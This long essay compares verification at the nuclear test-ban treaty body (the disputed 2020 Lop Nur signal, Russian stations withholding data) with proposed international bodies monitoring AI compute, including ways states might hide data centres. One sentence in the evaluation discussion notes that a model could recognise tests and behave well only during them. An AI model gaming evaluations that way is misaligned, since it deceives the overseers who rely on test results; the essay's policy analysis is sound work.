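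North Korea carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The network detected all six, according to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026). These are the easiest tests for the secretariat to discuss because North Korea has not signed the treaty, it announced each test, and the signals were strong.

Even so, the secretariat was cautious in its public statements. In April 2013 it announced that the Takasaki station had detected two forms of radioactive xenon, in proportions that pointed to nuclear fission more than 50 days earlier. North Korea had announced a test 55 days before the detection. The secretariat said that this timing fitted well, but that fission also occurs in reactors. The public learned which isotopes the station had found and roughly when they had formed, but did not get the underlying measurements.

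This caution had little practical effect because North Korea had already announced what the event was. It matters much more when the signal is weak and the suspected government denies a test.

### The accusation against China

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China was also preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls this the first direct US accusation that China had broken its obligations as a signatory. In a 2019 report, the US had said only that China "probably" carried out weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018.

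DiNanno also said China had muffled the explosions by setting them off in large underground cavities, a technique called decoupling. He gave a date for the 2020 test but apparently no time of day.

Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, replied the same day that the network could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Floyd said it had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" on 22 June 2020, the date of the reported tests in the hundreds of tonnes, and that later, more detailed analyses had not changed that finding.

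China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" on 11 February and said Washington was inventing a pretext for its own tests. The suspicion had some basis, since President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned that announcement just before he discussed China.

On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave more detail at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. He said a remote seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 9:18 GMT, about 720 kilometres away at Lop Nur, China's main nuclear test site (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). The station was the array at Makanchi, which Orda.kz's *Earthquake Recorded in Kazakhstan in 2020 May Have Been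 China's Nuclear Test* identifies as PS23, its number in the treaty's list of primary seismic stations.

Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that the event was anything other than "a singular explosion". He said the data fitted neither a mining blast nor an earthquake, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. He declined to tell Brumfiel whether the United States had other intelligence.

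The CTBTO issued its second statement that day. CTBTO (2026) reported "two very small seismic events", 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 on 22 June 2020. It gave coordinates for both and said both events were far below the 500-tonne level. It said nobody could confidently assess their cause from these data alone.

### Why the two statements differed

In *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, a commentary from the Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA), Osugi (2026) asks why Floyd first reported no sign of a test and then announced two events and their locations eleven days later. Osugi suggests that the secretariat and the US government may have been in contact, since the second statement came out on the day of Yeaw's talk.

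A simpler explanation is that the secretariat knew when to look. Yeaw had just given the time of the event to the minute, and the second statement opens with "At the specific time of 9:18am UTC". An analyst who knows the minute can look for signals too weak to stand out in a whole day of recordings. Private contact with Washington may have taken place, but the secretariat did not need it to find the two events.

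Independent work on the bulletin supports this explanation. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, found that the Reviewed Event Bulletin listed only one event around Lop Nur between 21 and 23 June, an ordinary earthquake at 10:38 on the 22nd. The bulletin that governments received in 2020 therefore did not include the two events at 9:18. A secretariat official who checked it on 6 February would have found nothing suspicious.

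The explanation is incomplete, though, because Floyd's first statement also mentioned "more detailed analyses". If those analyses covered the whole day, they may have found the two signals, and the secretariat may have decided the signals were too small to mention. The CTBTO does not appear to have published what the analyses involved.

Read literally, the statements are consistent, because the first denied only that the network had detected anything resembling a nuclear test. But if nobody can assess the cause of the two events, nobody can rule out an explosion. The first statement was therefore more reassuring than the evidence allowed.

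Specialists read too much into the first statement. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Rodgers and Bermudez quoted it as further confirmation that no seismic event had occurred at the site. Osugi misread the figures, writing that Floyd had put the two events in the hundreds of tonnes, when the second statement put them far below 500 tonnes. The secretariat could have prevented much of this confusion by explaining on 6 February that its network might well miss an explosion of the kind DiNanno had described.

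The second statement was unusually informative for an organization that withholds its event lists from the public. It gave the locations of two events that had been too weak for the bulletin. So the access rules leave the secretariat considerable freedom to describe data that outsiders cannot obtain. But the statement omitted the magnitudes and the names of the stations that had recorded the events, both of which an outside seismologist would have wanted.

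Floyd was more direct about the network's limits in Geneva on 23 February. In *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (Floyd, 2026), he said the system could not determine the origin of everything it detects, at least with today's technology. He said governments could pay for a more sensitive network, or take voluntary steps while the treaty's other means of verification remain unavailable.

### One weak signal at one station

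The most careful outside analysis came from NORSAR, which has access to IMS data as Norway's National Data Centre. In a 19 February press release quoted by Liang, NORSAR reported a small signal from the Lop Nur region at 9:18, with strong compressional waves and weaker shear waves.

Compressional waves push and pull the rock along their direction of travel, while shear waves shake it from side to side. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so it produces mainly compressional waves. An earthquake happens when two blocks of rock slip past each other, which usually produces strong shear waves. The signal at Makanchi therefore looked more like an explosion.

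However, an earthquake can send out strong compressional waves and weak shear waves in some directions, so a station in one of those directions can record an earthquake that looks like an explosion. Seismologists normally account for this by comparing recordings from stations on several sides of the event. NORSAR had only one good station and concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. Ben Dando, its head of seismology and verification, told Brumfiel that a natural event was still possible.

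A single station also gives a poor location. The array gives the direction, and the delay between the compressional and shear waves gives the distance. For a weak signal from hundreds of kilometres away, small errors in either can shift the estimated location by tens of kilometres. NORSAR warned that nobody could determine the location precisely.

NORSAR estimated the yield at 3 to 15 tonnes, according to Osugi, while Dando spoke of perhaps tens of tons. These figures assume an explosion in solid rock. According to a 2012 report from the US National Academy of Sciences, cited by Liang, muffling makes an explosion in rock like that at Lop Nur appear 20 to 40 times smaller. If there was an explosion and it was muffled, NORSAR's range would correspond to 60 to 600 tonnes.

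On 27 February 2022, a larger event, of magnitude 4.8, occurred close to the Lop Nur site. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) compared its waves with those of earlier earthquakes and nuclear tests and found that they looked more like those of the earthquakes. Analysts cannot make the same comparison for the 2020 signal. The waves of a magnitude 4.8 event are roughly a hundred times larger than those of a 2.75 event, and stations from central Asia to Alaska recorded the 2022 event clearly.

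### Searching catalogues and recordings

Rodgers and Bermudez relied on sources that anyone can use. They compared commercial satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They noted that China could have used another part of the site, and that a test in a tunnel might leave nothing visible from above.

They also searched public earthquake databases and found no event at the site on 22 June. The nearest candidate was a magnitude 4.1 earthquake about 200 kilometres away, 80 minutes after the alleged test. The European earthquake centre EMSC places it near the city of Ürümqi, and it is evidently the earthquake listed in the CTBTO's bulletin.

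The lack of an entry in public catalogues is weak evidence that nothing happened. Kitov estimates that even the CTBTO's bulletin for this part of Asia is complete only above about magnitude 4.0. Public catalogues draw on different stations, but all of them could easily miss a magnitude 2.75 event in a remote desert, whether it was an explosion or an earthquake.

Ivan Kitov, who co-wrote the 2012 manual chapter with Coyne and others, re-examined the IMS recordings. His method, *waveform cross-correlation*, uses the recording of a known event as a template and slides it along the new data to find a similar shape. Two events close together send waves through the same rock, so their recordings resemble each other even when one event is much smaller. The method can find signals about ten times weaker than those standard software detects.

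Kitov used 76 templates from the CTBTO's bulletin to search three days of recordings, from 21 to 23 June, because he did not know the hour of the alleged test or which time zone its date was in. His software found 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June, in a region where the bulletin listed one. Two-thirds of the 30 fell between 6:00 and 15:00 GMT, which suggested to him that most came from open-pit mines and other industry.

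No analyst had checked these automatic proposals, so some may be false. Kitov did not identify any of them as the alleged test. His result mainly shows how much activity in the area is too weak to appear in the bulletin. The signal at 9:18 falls in the busiest part of the day, so it could have been a blast at a mine or construction site, although Yeaw ruled out mining.

The choice of templates also limits what Kitov could have found. For stations at regional distances, the template event must be within several kilometres of the event being sought, and much of the region has no template that close. The bulletin began in 2000, four years after China's last declared test, so his templates cannot have included a Chinese nuclear explosion. *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* (Dengler, 2026) maps ten documented Chinese tests between 1990 and 1996. A search using recordings of those tests would be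 more informative, if the stations were already running then.

Liang quotes a 2020 report by two specialists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, who thought that templates from known test sites might reveal underground explosions of a few tons or less. That sensitivity would be enough to detect the alleged test, but only if it took place near an earlier one. No one seems to have published a search of this kind for 22 June 2020.

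### A firmer reading from Berlin

The German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) took the accusation more seriously. Its *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, published in August 2026, describes the signals as two clearly distinguishable explosions beneath the Lop Nur site and says they match neither natural earthquakes nor typical mining blasts.

Its main argument concerns the 12-second gap. If China set off a bomb in an underground cavity and the cavity then collapsed, the collapse would produce a second signal. SWP says the Makanchi station recorded such a signal. It then multiplies a US estimate of 10 tons for the explosion by 20 to 40 to allow for muffling. The result, 200 to 400 tons, seems too large for the experiments the treaty permits, so SWP infers a nuclear explosion probably took place.

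The CTBTO's coordinates fit this account poorly. The two points in its second statement are almost 60 kilometres apart, much too far for an explosion and the collapse of the cavity it created. Osugi estimates that both are also more than 100 kilometres from the test site. One station cannot locate events precisely, so the true locations could be closer to each other and to Lop Nur. But in that case the data are too imprecise to show that the events occurred beneath the site.

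SWP's reasoning about the yield is also partly circular. The estimate of 200 to 400 tons assumes that China muffled an explosion, so it is not independent evidence that there was one. Without that assumption, the estimate is about 10 tons, and a chemical explosion or a small earthquake could have caused the event. Earthquakes also often come in quick succession, so the pair of signals is not clear evidence of a cavity.

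SWP concedes that the evidence is inconclusive. It bases its conclusion partly on other grounds, such as the construction of tunnels and boreholes at Lop Nur and China's incentive to gather test data after only 45 declared tests. Those are reasons to be suspicious of China in general, but they are weak evidence of what happened at 9:18 on 22 June.

Yeaw himself described "a singular explosion", but SWP treats the second signal as important support for the accusation. The recordings should show whether Makanchi detected one event or two, but few of the people arguing about the case can look at them.

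### Would open data settle it?

The analyses rest on very different material, as the table shows.

| Analysis | Data behind it | Who can get the data |
|---|---|---|
| US government (Yeaw) | The Makanchi recording and other data that Yeaw did not describe | Member states have the recording; the rest is unavailable |
| CTBTO secretariat | IMS data from stations it did not name | Member states |
| NORSAR | A signal from one high-quality station | Member states |
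| Kitov | IMS recordings for three days, and the Reviewed Event Bulletin | Member states; researchers could request the recordings under contract |
| Rodgers and Bermudez | Two satellite images and public earthquake databases | Anyone, though commercial images may cost money |
| SWP | Accounts of the Makanchi signal and a US yield estimate | The accounts are public, the recordings behind them less clearly so |

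It is unclear whether outsiders can download the Makanchi recordings. Brumfiel refers to "public seismic readings", but this may mean only the figures that Yeaw announced. If Kazakhstan does not already publish the recordings, it presumably could, as some other host countries do with theirs.

If the recording were published, university seismologists could check whether it shows one event or two, measure the compressional and shear waves themselves, and look at other stations for traces that a first search had missed. They could also try Kitov's method with better templates. Officials would find it harder to make confident claims that the recording did not support.

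But openness would probably not reveal what caused the event. NORSAR had full access to the network's data and still could not determine the cause, because the signal was weak and was recorded at only one station. More analysts would not change that. China and the United States, as member states, already have the recording and still disagree.

Recordings from nearer the event would help much more than opening the Vienna archive. Paul Richards, an American seismologist who has long worked on test-ban monitoring, has called for regional data from China, whose earthquake network has stations closer to Lop Nur than Makanchi is. If several of them recorded the event from different sides, their data could show whether the rock had slipped or burst outward. The data could also show the event's depth, and a depth of ten kilometres would rule out a bomb.

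Even then, some people would doubt recordings that the accused government had released six years later. IMS stations sign their data digitally, but an ordinary earthquake station may not. Faking recordings from many stations would be difficult, though, because they would have to agree with one another and with the signal at Makanchi. China could make the recordings more credible by publishing the same stations' data for other earthquakes, which foreign seismologists could compare with their own.

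The prospects for such a release look poor. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), notes that a 2020 US report complained that China was blocking the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors. Personal contact between scientists has also become risky. *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months* (Valerio and McCarthy, 2026) reports that China had been holding the American seismologist Youlin Chen since November 2024 on spying charges. A US senator called the detention wrongful. Whatever the facts of the case, it would discourage a Chinese colleague from sharing recordings from Xinjiang.

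SWP points out that the United States could release more too, but accepts that Washington has reasons to protect its intelligence sources. A few days after Yeaw's talk, fnnews' *U.S. Cites "Evidence of Underground Nuclear Explosion at China's Lop Nur* (2026), citing the Associated Press, reported that Washington had declassified new information and was using it to press China and Russia to join arms control talks. No release so far seems to include anything an outside laboratory could test, such as radioactive traces.

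If the treaty had been in force, the United States could have asked China for an explanation through the CTBTO or requested an inspection. Osugi thinks consultation would probably have clarified the matter. An inspection would have been harder. The treaty's protocol limits the search area to 1,000 square kilometres and to no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction, so a single inspection could not have covered both of the CTBTO's points. The United States would first have needed a better estimate of the location, perhaps from satellites or other intelligence.

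In September 2026, Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quoted a Wall Street Journal report that the United States and China had been quietly holding talks about China's nuclear arsenal amid American doubts about China's compliance with the test ban. By October the Trump administration was pushing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026). Earlier in the year, Rodgers and Bermudez had proposed visits to the American, Russian and Chinese test sites. According to SWP, China and Russia had both turned down an earlier American invitation to observe the Nevada site.

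Visits now could not establish what happened in 2020, but they might make future accusations easier to check. The United States is also trying to improve its own detection. *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (Singh, 2026) reports that the country set off chemical explosives underground on 30 September to learn how to recognize a muffled explosion. If Washington published the results, they could help every analyst of the Makanchi signal.

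### The Russian stations that stopped sending

Open access to the data in Vienna is useful only if the data arrive there. On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of the state nuclear company Rosatom. Radiation rose briefly in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. Seismic and infrasound stations of the IMS recorded the blast, and radionuclide stations further away had a chance of detecting any radioactive material it released.

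Two Russian radionuclide stations, at Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data on 10 August. Stations at Bilibino and Zalesovo stopped on 13 August, the CTBTO told journalists at the time. The operators reported communication and network problems. Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said that sending the data was voluntary. At least two of the stations came back online later that month and began sending the missing data.

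The timing makes deliberate withholding the more likely explanation, although four stations could lose their connections within days of one another by chance. Since Russia runs the stations, the secretariat could do little except ask for the data. The interruption affected other governments as much as the public. The missing data concerned an accident unrelated to nuclear testing, so a host country may withhold data to protect other kinds of secrets.

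The CTBTO published no measurements, but it did make public that four stations had stopped sending data after an accident that Russia was reluctant to explain. This disclosure drew more attention to the accident than uneventful readings would have. A host that plans to withhold data therefore has to take such publicity into account.

Late data are better than none, but not quite as good as data delivered on time, because a delay lets the host examine the results before anyone else sees them. Digital signatures also cannot show whether a station sampled the air properly.

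### Radioactive traces over northern Europe

The secretariat was much more forthcoming about an unexplained detection in June 2020. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, announced on Twitter on 26 June that the IMS station in Stockholm had detected caesium-134, caesium-137 and ruthenium-103 on 22 and 23 June. The levels were higher than usual but harmless. He added a map of the area the material could have come from in the preceding 72 hours, which included western Russia and parts of the Nordic and Baltic countries.

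The alleged Chinese test has the same date, but the two events seem unconnected. Air could not have travelled from Lop Nur to Stockholm in a day, and the area on Zerbo's map was in northern Europe. The caesium-134 in the mixture also suggested a reactor source.

Zerbo said the source was probably civilian and that identifying it was outside the CTBTO's mandate. The Dutch public health institute calculated that the material came from the direction of western Russia. The company that runs Russia's nuclear power plants replied that its north-western plants were working normally, and no country admitted to a release.

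The announcement went further than the secretariat had felt able to go after Fukushima, when it had no mandate to publish its readings. Member states do not appear to have changed the rules in between. Zerbo may have treated a short description of a detection as an official statement rather than a release of data. The announcement was also easier to make because the Nordic radiation authorities had already published their own detections that week, the levels posed no danger, and the isotopes made a nuclear test unlikely.

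The map was still politically sensitive, since it covered part of a powerful member state. Zerbo published it without saying who was responsible and let national agencies draw narrower conclusions from their own measurements. They had these measurements because Europe has many radiation detectors outside the IMS. Outsiders had no comparable network to consult about the tremor near Lop Nur.

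## What an AI monitoring body would record and who would see it

No international body checks limits on AI development today, but researchers have drawn up fairly detailed plans for one. Most of the plans centre on specialized computer chips. Developers need thousands of these chips to *train* an advanced AI model, a process in which months of computation turn a mass of data into a working system. Outsiders can spot the largest data centres, but finding out what the chips inside are doing is much harder, and private companies own most of the evidence.

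### Models other than the CTBTO

The plans borrow heavily from arms control, but not much from the CTBTO. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, lists the bodies that scholars have taken as models, including the IAEA, the UN's civil aviation agency, the climate panel IPCC and the physics laboratory CERN. The IAEA is also one of five case studies in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). For *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the closest precedent is perhaps START, the 1991 treaty that limited US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons.

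War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* draws on the talks that failed to ban underground nuclear tests in 1963. It argues that the two governments' rival figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither figure came from a seismologist.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, briefly praises the CTBTO's own network, the IMS, as among the strongest verification systems in nuclear arms control and knows of no major failure. The most complete draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work towards AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) mentions the 1996 treaty once, as a precedent for protecting the satellites and other tools that states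 use to check on one another. Few of these works seem to discuss who may see the CTBTO's data, although the organization has worked under rules on this since 1998.

### Six kinds of data

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Seven would keep a register of where the chips are, seven would send inspectors into data centres, six would use satellites, and five would monitor electricity use. A body with these powers would probably hold most of what the table lists.

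| Data | Who produces it | What it would reveal | Could outsiders observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip locations and sales | Manufacturers, sellers and owners, with governments compiling the registers | How much computing power each company and country has, and where | Partly: most owners and many large sites, but few small ones |
| Data-centre power use | Grid companies, meters inside the building, satellites | The size of the site; fine readings may show what kind of work the chips are doing | The rough scale of a large site, but not the fine readings |
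| Records of large training runs | Developers | Computer code, training data, the amount of computation and sometimes the model itself | Only what the developer publishes |
| Evaluation results | The body's own testers, or the developer | What a model can do, including anything dangerous | For models on public release, but not for internal ones |
| Incident reports | Developers, governments, whistleblowers | Breaches and accidents, and perhaps who reported them | Only when the effects are public |
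| Inspection findings | Inspectors | Whether the chips match the register, plus whatever else the inspectors see | No |

Outsiders already know who owns most of the world's advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which combined company documents, building permits and satellite images to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to their owners, but located the buildings for only 15% of the total. The group was looking only for big sites, so a more thorough search would find more buildings.

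The draft by Scher and colleagues would require governments to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would give the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

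Satellites could not check most of that register. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A secret cluster could be some 600 times larger than the draft allows and still go undetected by satellite. The test ban has a similar gap between what it forbids and what the IMS can reliably detect.

Training records reveal much more than chip registers do. The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require governments to report any run above 10²² before it starts. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower figure and two years to reach the higher one. Each report would have to include all the code and training data, and Scher and colleagues recognize that the data may contain medical records, trade secrets or classified material. Staff of the monitoring body could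 examine the data only under supervision, and inspectors could not take storage devices away.

An evaluation result seems more suitable for publication, but it is weaker evidence than a seismic recording. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that AI has no equivalent method for detecting harm in advance. A reassuring score may only mean that the testers asked the wrong questions. Outsiders can test a model that is on sale, but those tests don't show how models that a company uses only internally behave. A dishonest developer might also recognize the tests and make the model behave well during them.

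The proposals cover incidents in less detail. Under the draft treaty, a government that discovers a forbidden training run must halt and report it, and researchers who accidentally discover a banned technique would have a secure way to report it. The draft also protects whistleblowers and even offers them asylum. Scher and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act already extends EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. A whistleblower's report may be hard to publish even after editing, because only a handful of employees could have known what it contains.

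### Two governments would see everything

The draft treaty would require its monitoring body, the Coalition Technical Body, to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, including registers, monitoring data and inspection results. The two countries would initially be the only members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement, and each could veto the technical body's decisions.

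Other member states have no comparable right. The Council may invite some of them to its discussions and give them sensitive information for that purpose, and in a dispute it would hand over whatever it considered appropriate. The test-ban treaty, by contrast, gives all states parties equal access. Djibouti may lack analysts, but it can ask the CTBTO for the recordings, so a small country would be worse off under the AI draft than Djibouti is under the treaty.

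Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that the two leading AI powers would insist on verifying each other's compliance themselves. They probably would, but that does not justify requiring a third country that gave up its own AI ambitions to trust the conclusions of the two countries it has most reason to worry about.

The draft also seems to contradict itself about who can get copies of the models, the most sensitive item. A government must give the technical body copies of a monitored model on request, including the finished version, and the technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China. But a later article guarantees that no country will gain access to a model it did not train unless the owner agrees. The guarantee would presumably take precedence, since few developers would accept the sharing rule, but the drafters would have to write an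 exception to that rule.

Inspection findings would be filtered earlier, before they reached the Executive Council. Each country could face up to 20 challenge inspections a year and would have to let the inspectors in within 24 hours. The inspected country and the country that requested the inspection would both approve the team. The inspectors would report only what was relevant to the agreement, so a Chinese inspector who noticed an unrelated American military program would be supposed to keep quiet about it.

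The public would depend largely on the head of the technical body for information. He or she could release any details of the body's tests if he or she judged that this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction, but ordinary scientific or public interest would not be enough. The Council could recall the head, and either government could probably veto a release. A country that took military or other forceful action against a forbidden project would also have to explain its reasons publicly.

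The articles include no channel like the CTBTO's vDEC contracts for outside researchers, and no date after which old records become public. Some of these provisions could go into the annexes left for negotiators to write. The CTBTO's access rules came two years after its treaty, so the omission is not unusual.

### Tests that reveal only a result

Other researchers have tried to design systems in which nobody needs to see secret information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes declarations of who owns chips from declarations of how the owners use them. Declarations of use are much more sensitive because they would cover training data, code and *model weights*, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copied these would have the core of the company's product.

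One possible solution is a security feature called Confidential Computing, which some AI chips already have. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer and the inspecting side agree on a computer program that will carry out the test, and both examine its code.
2. The developer supplies its model in encrypted form, and the inspectors supply their test questions in the same way. Only the agreed program can read either.
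3. The chip runs the program in a protected area and attaches a digital signature, which shows that the result came from that program.

The result might be a single word, pass or fail. Baker and colleagues say a longer answer would be more informative but could leak more. Stealing a large model may require copying terabytes of data, but a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential testing with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect a determined government could hack the current versions, so it would be premature to base a treaty on them.

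Two related designs rely on separate equipment. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes devices that record the traffic between chips, so that each side can repeat parts of the computation on machines it trusts and compare the answers. The two sides would share the results in a controlled, confidential way. IAPS's *Verification for International AI Governance* describes special hardware installed in data centres and connected to a separate data centre that both sides have checked. A less technical plan, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would protect trade secrets by inspecting only the largest clusters, perhaps just opening a few random racks to check for tampering with the remote monitoring.

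Baker and colleagues deliberately leave open which organizations should do the checking, and therefore who would receive the results. They mention publication mainly as an example of a rule that states might want to verify, such as a requirement that developers disclose their most advanced models, the computation used to train them, or their test results. That duty would fall on companies and would not determine whether the monitoring body should publish anything itself, which would matter a good deal to a country that received only a pass or fail.

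### The IAEA already handles this kind of data

The IAEA is a better guide to these problems than the CTBTO in one respect, because much of its information comes from inside working facilities. According to Baker, operators of nuclear plants keep accounts of their uranium and plutonium, governments send those accounts to the agency, and inspectors check them by counting, weighing and taking samples. The agency also has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and about 400 radiation detectors and other sensors. An AI monitoring body would check accounts of chips and computation in much the same way.

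The IAEA's standard agreement requires it to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets, the same phrase as in the test-ban treaty. Scher and colleagues note that IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks, but that the agency still publishes regular, detailed reports. A duty to protect secrets is evidently compatible with publishing a good deal, at least once somebody has separated the findings from the raw accounts.

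The IAEA also judges whether countries are complying, whereas the CTBTO leaves that judgement to its members. The IAEA can report a country to the UN Security Council without proof of a weapons program, because it cannot verify that the country is complying. Baker finds that in practice it does this only in serious cases.

The IAEA finds most suspected secret facilities through tips from national intelligence agencies, and an AI body would probably rely on such tips too, as Scher and colleagues expect. Intelligence agencies commonly share information on condition that the recipient passes it to nobody else without permission. An AI body might therefore be unable to publish its reasons for an inspection even if its own rules allowed it. The CTBTO does not need an intelligence agency's permission to publish a recording from one of its own stations.

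### Where the comparison with the IMS holds

Electricity use is the closest AI equivalent of a seismic signal. An H100 draws about 700 watts, as much as an average American home, so a large data centre needs as much power as a small city. Its transmission lines, substations and cooling equipment are visible from space, and its waste heat shows up in infrared images. Like a tremor, these signs are by-products that the owner cannot easily suppress, and foreigners can observe them without permission.

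Signs of high power use are also ambiguous. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants draw amounts of power comparable to data centres, just as quarry blasts can resemble small nuclear explosions. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has turned one into a secret data centre. An unusual power line is a reason to look more closely, as is an event that the CTBTO cannot screen out.

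An evader could try to hide a data centre in the sea, much as a cavern can muffle a nuclear explosion. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, considered a seabed cluster equal to 100,000 H100s, which would draw 150 to 200 megawatts. They concluded that satellites would be unlikely to notice its heat except in shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones would do slightly better, but analysts would have trouble identifying the source of the noise.

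Building it would be harder to hide. The world has about 60 cable-laying ships, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can lay power cables, and their transponders make them possible to track. Repairs would also be a constant problem. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Teague and colleagues therefore think a cheating government would more likely put its chips underground or disguise the building as an ordinary factory.

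Outside observation of data centres is harder for the observed country to interrupt than the IMS. Russia could stop four radionuclide stations from sending data in 2019 because it ran them, but a country cannot switch off a foreign satellite. Anyone can buy some of the satellite images, so secrecy at the monitoring body would do little to hide the existence of a very large data centre.

### Where it fails

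Outside observation, such as satellite imagery, can show the size of a data centre but not whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions with an old one. To tell the difference, the monitoring body needs measurements from inside, such as the traffic between chips, which is much heavier during training with current methods. Only the owner can provide these measurements. The IMS also needs a host country's cooperation to run a station, but stations in several countries can detect the same explosion, and the country that set it off controls only its own stations.

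An AI monitoring body's data would also be more dangerous if it leaked. A seismic recording of a nuclear test does not help anyone build a bomb, but anyone who stole a model's weights would have a working model. Governments worry that IMS data might embarrass them or expose a submarine. A leak from an AI monitoring body could give a rival a product that cost billions of dollars, or give a terrorist group the capability that the agreement was supposed to contain.

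An AI body's raw records would need the most protection. A bare pass or fail would contain no trade secrets, though a fail might still amount to an accusation. At the CTBTO, by contrast, member states guard the screened bulletin more closely than the recordings. If governments received only the AI body's verdict, they could not re-examine the evidence as NORSAR did with the signal from Lop Nur, so they would have to settle their disagreements beforehand, when they chose the test.

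The physical signal is also likely to shrink. A one-kiloton explosion in hard rock shakes the ground as much today as it did in 1996. But Scher and colleagues cite estimates that better methods have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for four years, about 120 chips could do what 10,000 do now, and no satellite would find them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips will be the first part of verification to fail. The draft treaty tries to prevent this by banning research into more efficient methods.

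An AI body that kept its records would have one advantage over the CTBTO. Inspectors who doubted a declared training run could repeat part of it, or demand more detail than the first test had revealed, whereas nobody can record the 2020 tremor again from a better position. Baker and colleagues suggest that the body might store data on how people use AI models for only a few days, to protect privacy rather than to save money. They estimate that storage would add around 0.01% to the cost of running a model. Analysts could go back to the IMS archive in 2026 because it still held the recordings from 2020, but evidence of a model's misuse might be gone if the accusation came six years later.

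## Secrecy and openness weighed for an AI monitoring body

Some of an AI monitoring body's records could do great harm if they leaked, so the case for secrecy is stronger there than at the CTBTO. Political scientists who study arms control have made that case in some detail. The case for openness rests more on experience, including several episodes in the AI industry in the second half of 2026.

### Catching cheats without helping a rival

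In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that governments seldom agree to limit weapons, even when an agreement would save both sides money, because inspectors see more than the weapons they came to count. A visit to a military base, for example, can also show them how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman consider the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because a country could end that fear by letting the other side inspect.

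An agreement therefore requires monitoring that catches cheating often enough to deter it, but reveals so little else that the watching country would rather keep the agreement than break it and use what it has learned. If no amount of monitoring does both, the two sides keep arming.

A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Country B has promised country A not to train AI models above a certain size. Compared with having no agreement, the deal is worth 20 points to B and 10 to A. A secret training run would cost B 4 points and have a one-in-five chance of producing a model worth 100 points, after which B would no longer need the deal. If the run fails and A has detected it, the deal collapses and B gets nothing more. If the run fails and A has noticed nothing, B keeps its 20 points. With *d* as A's chance of detecting the run, cheating is worth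 on average:

−4 + (0.2 × 100) + (0.8 × (1 − *d*) × 20) = 32 − 16*d*

Honesty is worth 20 points to B, so cheating stops paying once *d* reaches 75%.

Country A is also tempted to break the deal, because the measurements that raise *d* reveal how B trains its models and where B's data centres are vulnerable. Suppose A could gain 12*d* points by breaking the deal and using this knowledge, or 20*d* points if monitoring exposes more of B's secrets. A keeps the deal as long as this gain stays below 10.

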